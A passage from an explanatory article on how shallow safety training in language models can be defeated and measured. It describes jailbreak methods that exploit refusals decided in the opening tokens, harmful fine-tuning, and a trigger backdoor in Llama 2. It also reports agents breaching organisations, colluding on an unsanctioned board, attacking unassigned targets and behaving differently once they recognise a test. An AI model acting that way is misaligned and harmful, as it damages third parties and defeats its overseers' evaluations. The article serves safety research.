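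Qi and colleagues then checked whether real chat models relied on this shortcut. They compared the chat and pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two versions was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so the chat model behaved much like the pretrained one when it was far into a harmful answer.

Training can change only the opening of a harmful reply and still make the whole reply unlikely, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probability of its opening and the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, once it has started, continues with probability 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe. But if an attacker gets the model past the opening, the probability that it continues is 0.9.

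Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example replies don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In PPO, once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover. DPO trains on complete harmful replies, but its loss depends on each reply's total log-probability, and making the first few tokens much less likely can lower that total by itself.

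How far DPO's effect extends into a reply seems to depend on how developers run the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in planned stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. The staged models also resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the opening of the reply.

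Several kinds of attack exploit shallow refusals. GCG, for example, searches for text that makes a compliant opening likely. Other attacks generate many replies at varied settings until one doesn't open with a refusal. Repeated attempts alone can be enough. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will work.

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately, as usual. The other half of the time, the text included 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to break off and refuse. To preserve its usefulness, they also trained it on its own earlier replies to ordinary requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies under each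 attack.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automatically found attack text | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The improvement against harmful openings is the least surprising, because the training covered that attack. The drop in the other two rows is better evidence that deeper refusals help in general, though automatically found text still worked nearly a fifth of the time. On a test of ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test doesn't measure whether the model also started cutting off harmless answers about dangerous-sounding subjects.

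A model may still represent harm internally when it no longer refuses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a harmful reply, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A probe at that marker could detect that the reply was harmful, and the signal was clearer the longer the reply had run. The signal was much weaker in the reply's own tokens. If this remains true under attack, developers could use it to stop a harmful reply at any point.

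### Losing refusals in later training

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of replies that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most, as one would expect if the model's refusals depended mainly on those tokens.

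Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after ordinary fine-tuning and after a version that protects the opening tokens. Before fine-tuning, 1.5% of Llama 2's replies and 1.8% of Gemma's were harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, protected | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
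| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Training Llama 2 to summarise conversations produced a model that gave harmful replies to nearly a quarter of harmful requests. Gemma hardly changed when trained on the same data, so this risk varies a lot between models.

The protected version gives each token a weight in the update:

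weight = 2 / (1 + e^(β_t × d))

Here d is how far the token's log-probability has risen above its value in the original chat model, and β_t sets how strongly training limits change at position t. Every weight starts at 1. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If a token's log-probability has risen by 2, its weight is 0.04 at the third position and 0.90 at the thirtieth. The first few tokens therefore stay close to the original model, while later tokens can change more freely.

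This reduced usefulness only slightly, except that Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it only works when the company that owns the model runs the fine-tuning, because someone who has downloaded the parameters can use the ordinary loss. The recovery training from the previous experiment also helped the model keep more of its refusals when it was fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo that training's effect.

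A safety result therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents can't rely on the developer's figures and needs to run the tests again.

### Looking inside the model

A model can pass behavioural tests with shallow refusals, so researchers have also compared how the training methods change models internally. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using versions of UltraFeedback. For each resulting model, they trained a probe to tell from its internal activity which of two replies people or models had preferred. They also measured how well each model converses using MT-Bench, a set of questions on which a model judge scores the answers out of 10.

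| Training | Llama 3.2 probe accuracy | Llama 3.2 chat score | Qwen3 probe accuracy | Qwen3 chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 84.4% | 6.33 | 89.0% | 7.35 |
| PPO | 84.7% | 6.23 | 89.0% | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 6.62 | 89.1% | 7.33 |
| DPO | 80.3% | 6.45 | 84.7% | 7.39 |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 6.36 | 94.8% | 7.35 |
| KTO | 95.8% | 6.31 | 97.0% | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 2.12 | 85.4% | 5.41 |

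The methods other than ORPO produced very similar chat scores but quite different probe results. KTO and GRPO made preferred replies easier to identify from the model's internal activity, and DPO made them harder to identify. Matching each model's features (recurring patterns of activity) before and after training suggested that DPO had changed the direction of many shared features, while ORPO had weakened them. In the third model, SmolLM3, DPO and ORPO barely changed the probe's accuracy, and ORPO did not ruin the chat score.

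Some of these differences may come from the set-up. The methods used different versions of the dataset, and ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which may be why ORPO did so badly.

Sinha and colleagues did not test safety, so their probe results do not rank the methods by safety. A probe finds information in a model whether or not the model uses it when writing. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, the KTO model answered far more unfamiliar harmful requests than the DPO model did, the opposite of what the probe results might suggest. The probe results do show that preference training can change the activity a probe depends on, so anyone who monitors a model with a probe should check the probe again after each round of training.

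### Scores that mostly measure ability

Tests of truthfulness and moral judgement have a different weakness, because a model that knows more will usually do better on them. To measure this effect, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on a dozen general benchmarks, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

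| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes by website visitors | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

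The general capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with capability than these benchmarks did with each other. A company that releases a larger model and reports a better TruthfulQA score as progress on safety may have shown only that the larger model knows more. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not the company intends it.

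Small details of a test can determine whether it measures safety or mostly general capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't contain the answer and a biased model may rely on a stereotype. It also has control questions, where the text does contain the answer, so they mostly test reading. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the controls. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the control questions as a measure of safety.

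A safety test that correlates with capability can still measure something people need. A patient benefits from correct medical information whether it came from safety training or from a bigger model. A low correlation also doesn't make a test good. But a high correlation does rule out crediting preference training for a difference in scores between two models of different ability.

Comparing the same model before and after training, as Li and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem, but training can also change a model's general ability. Their models had to pick an answer from a list, so their truthfulness scores might have fallen partly because they had become worse at multiple-choice questions. Running a few ordinary multiple-choice tests alongside TruthfulQA would help show whether this had happened.

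### Agents and the limits of single replies

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns what a model writes in reply to one prompt. An agent acts many times, and it can do harm even when each action looks reasonable.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity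 tests*, July 2026).

These cases don't show that preference training caused the behaviour, since current models go through many other kinds of training. But a labeller comparing two replies might miss this kind of harm, because one of those messages could look like nothing more than a polite request for a file. Whether the request was harmful depended on what the agent had permission to do, what it had already done, and how another agent would use the file.

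Small risks also add up over long tasks. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of overstepping its authority with each action, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in a task of 500 actions. The useful figure is therefore the share of complete runs in which the agent overstepped its authority.

The UK's AI Security Institute has directly measured a difference in safety between two models that no set of preference pairs could have shown. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026), the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's protective cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

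METR's investigation also bears on whether tests predict behaviour in use. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, so they were evidently treating the task as a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more trials gives a more precise estimate only of how it behaves in tests.

Qi and colleagues built an artificial example of a model that can pass safety tests but still behave harmfully in use. They fine-tuned Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The model gave harmful replies to 7.6% of requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. They trained this behavior deliberately, but a model might learn to respond to signs of a test in less obvious ways. Developers can make tests more like real work and compare the results with records from actual use, but neither step can prove that a model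 behaves the same when it detects no test.

### A checklist for a safety claim

A developer who says that preference training made a model safer should be able to provide the following:

- Separate results for refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, withstanding attack and, for an agent, staying within its authority.
- Scores for the same model before SFT, after SFT and after the preference step. Without the middle one, PPO or DPO may get the credit or the blame for what SFT did.
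- The number and source of the test prompts, the sampling settings, and an upper limit on the failure rate as well as the observed rate.
- The rate of refusals on harmless requests that look dangerous, along with a measure of general quality, from the same saved copy of the model.
- Tests in which the safe answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no.
- Evidence that any gain in truthfulness or moral judgement is larger than the model's gain in general ability would predict.
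- Human checks of the model judge, concentrated on the replies that decide close comparisons.
- Results from attackers who could make many attempts and adapt to the model's defences. If customers can fine-tune the model, it also needs testing after fine-tuning on both harmful and innocent data.
- For agents, complete runs with written limits on what the agent may do, and a record of every action it took.
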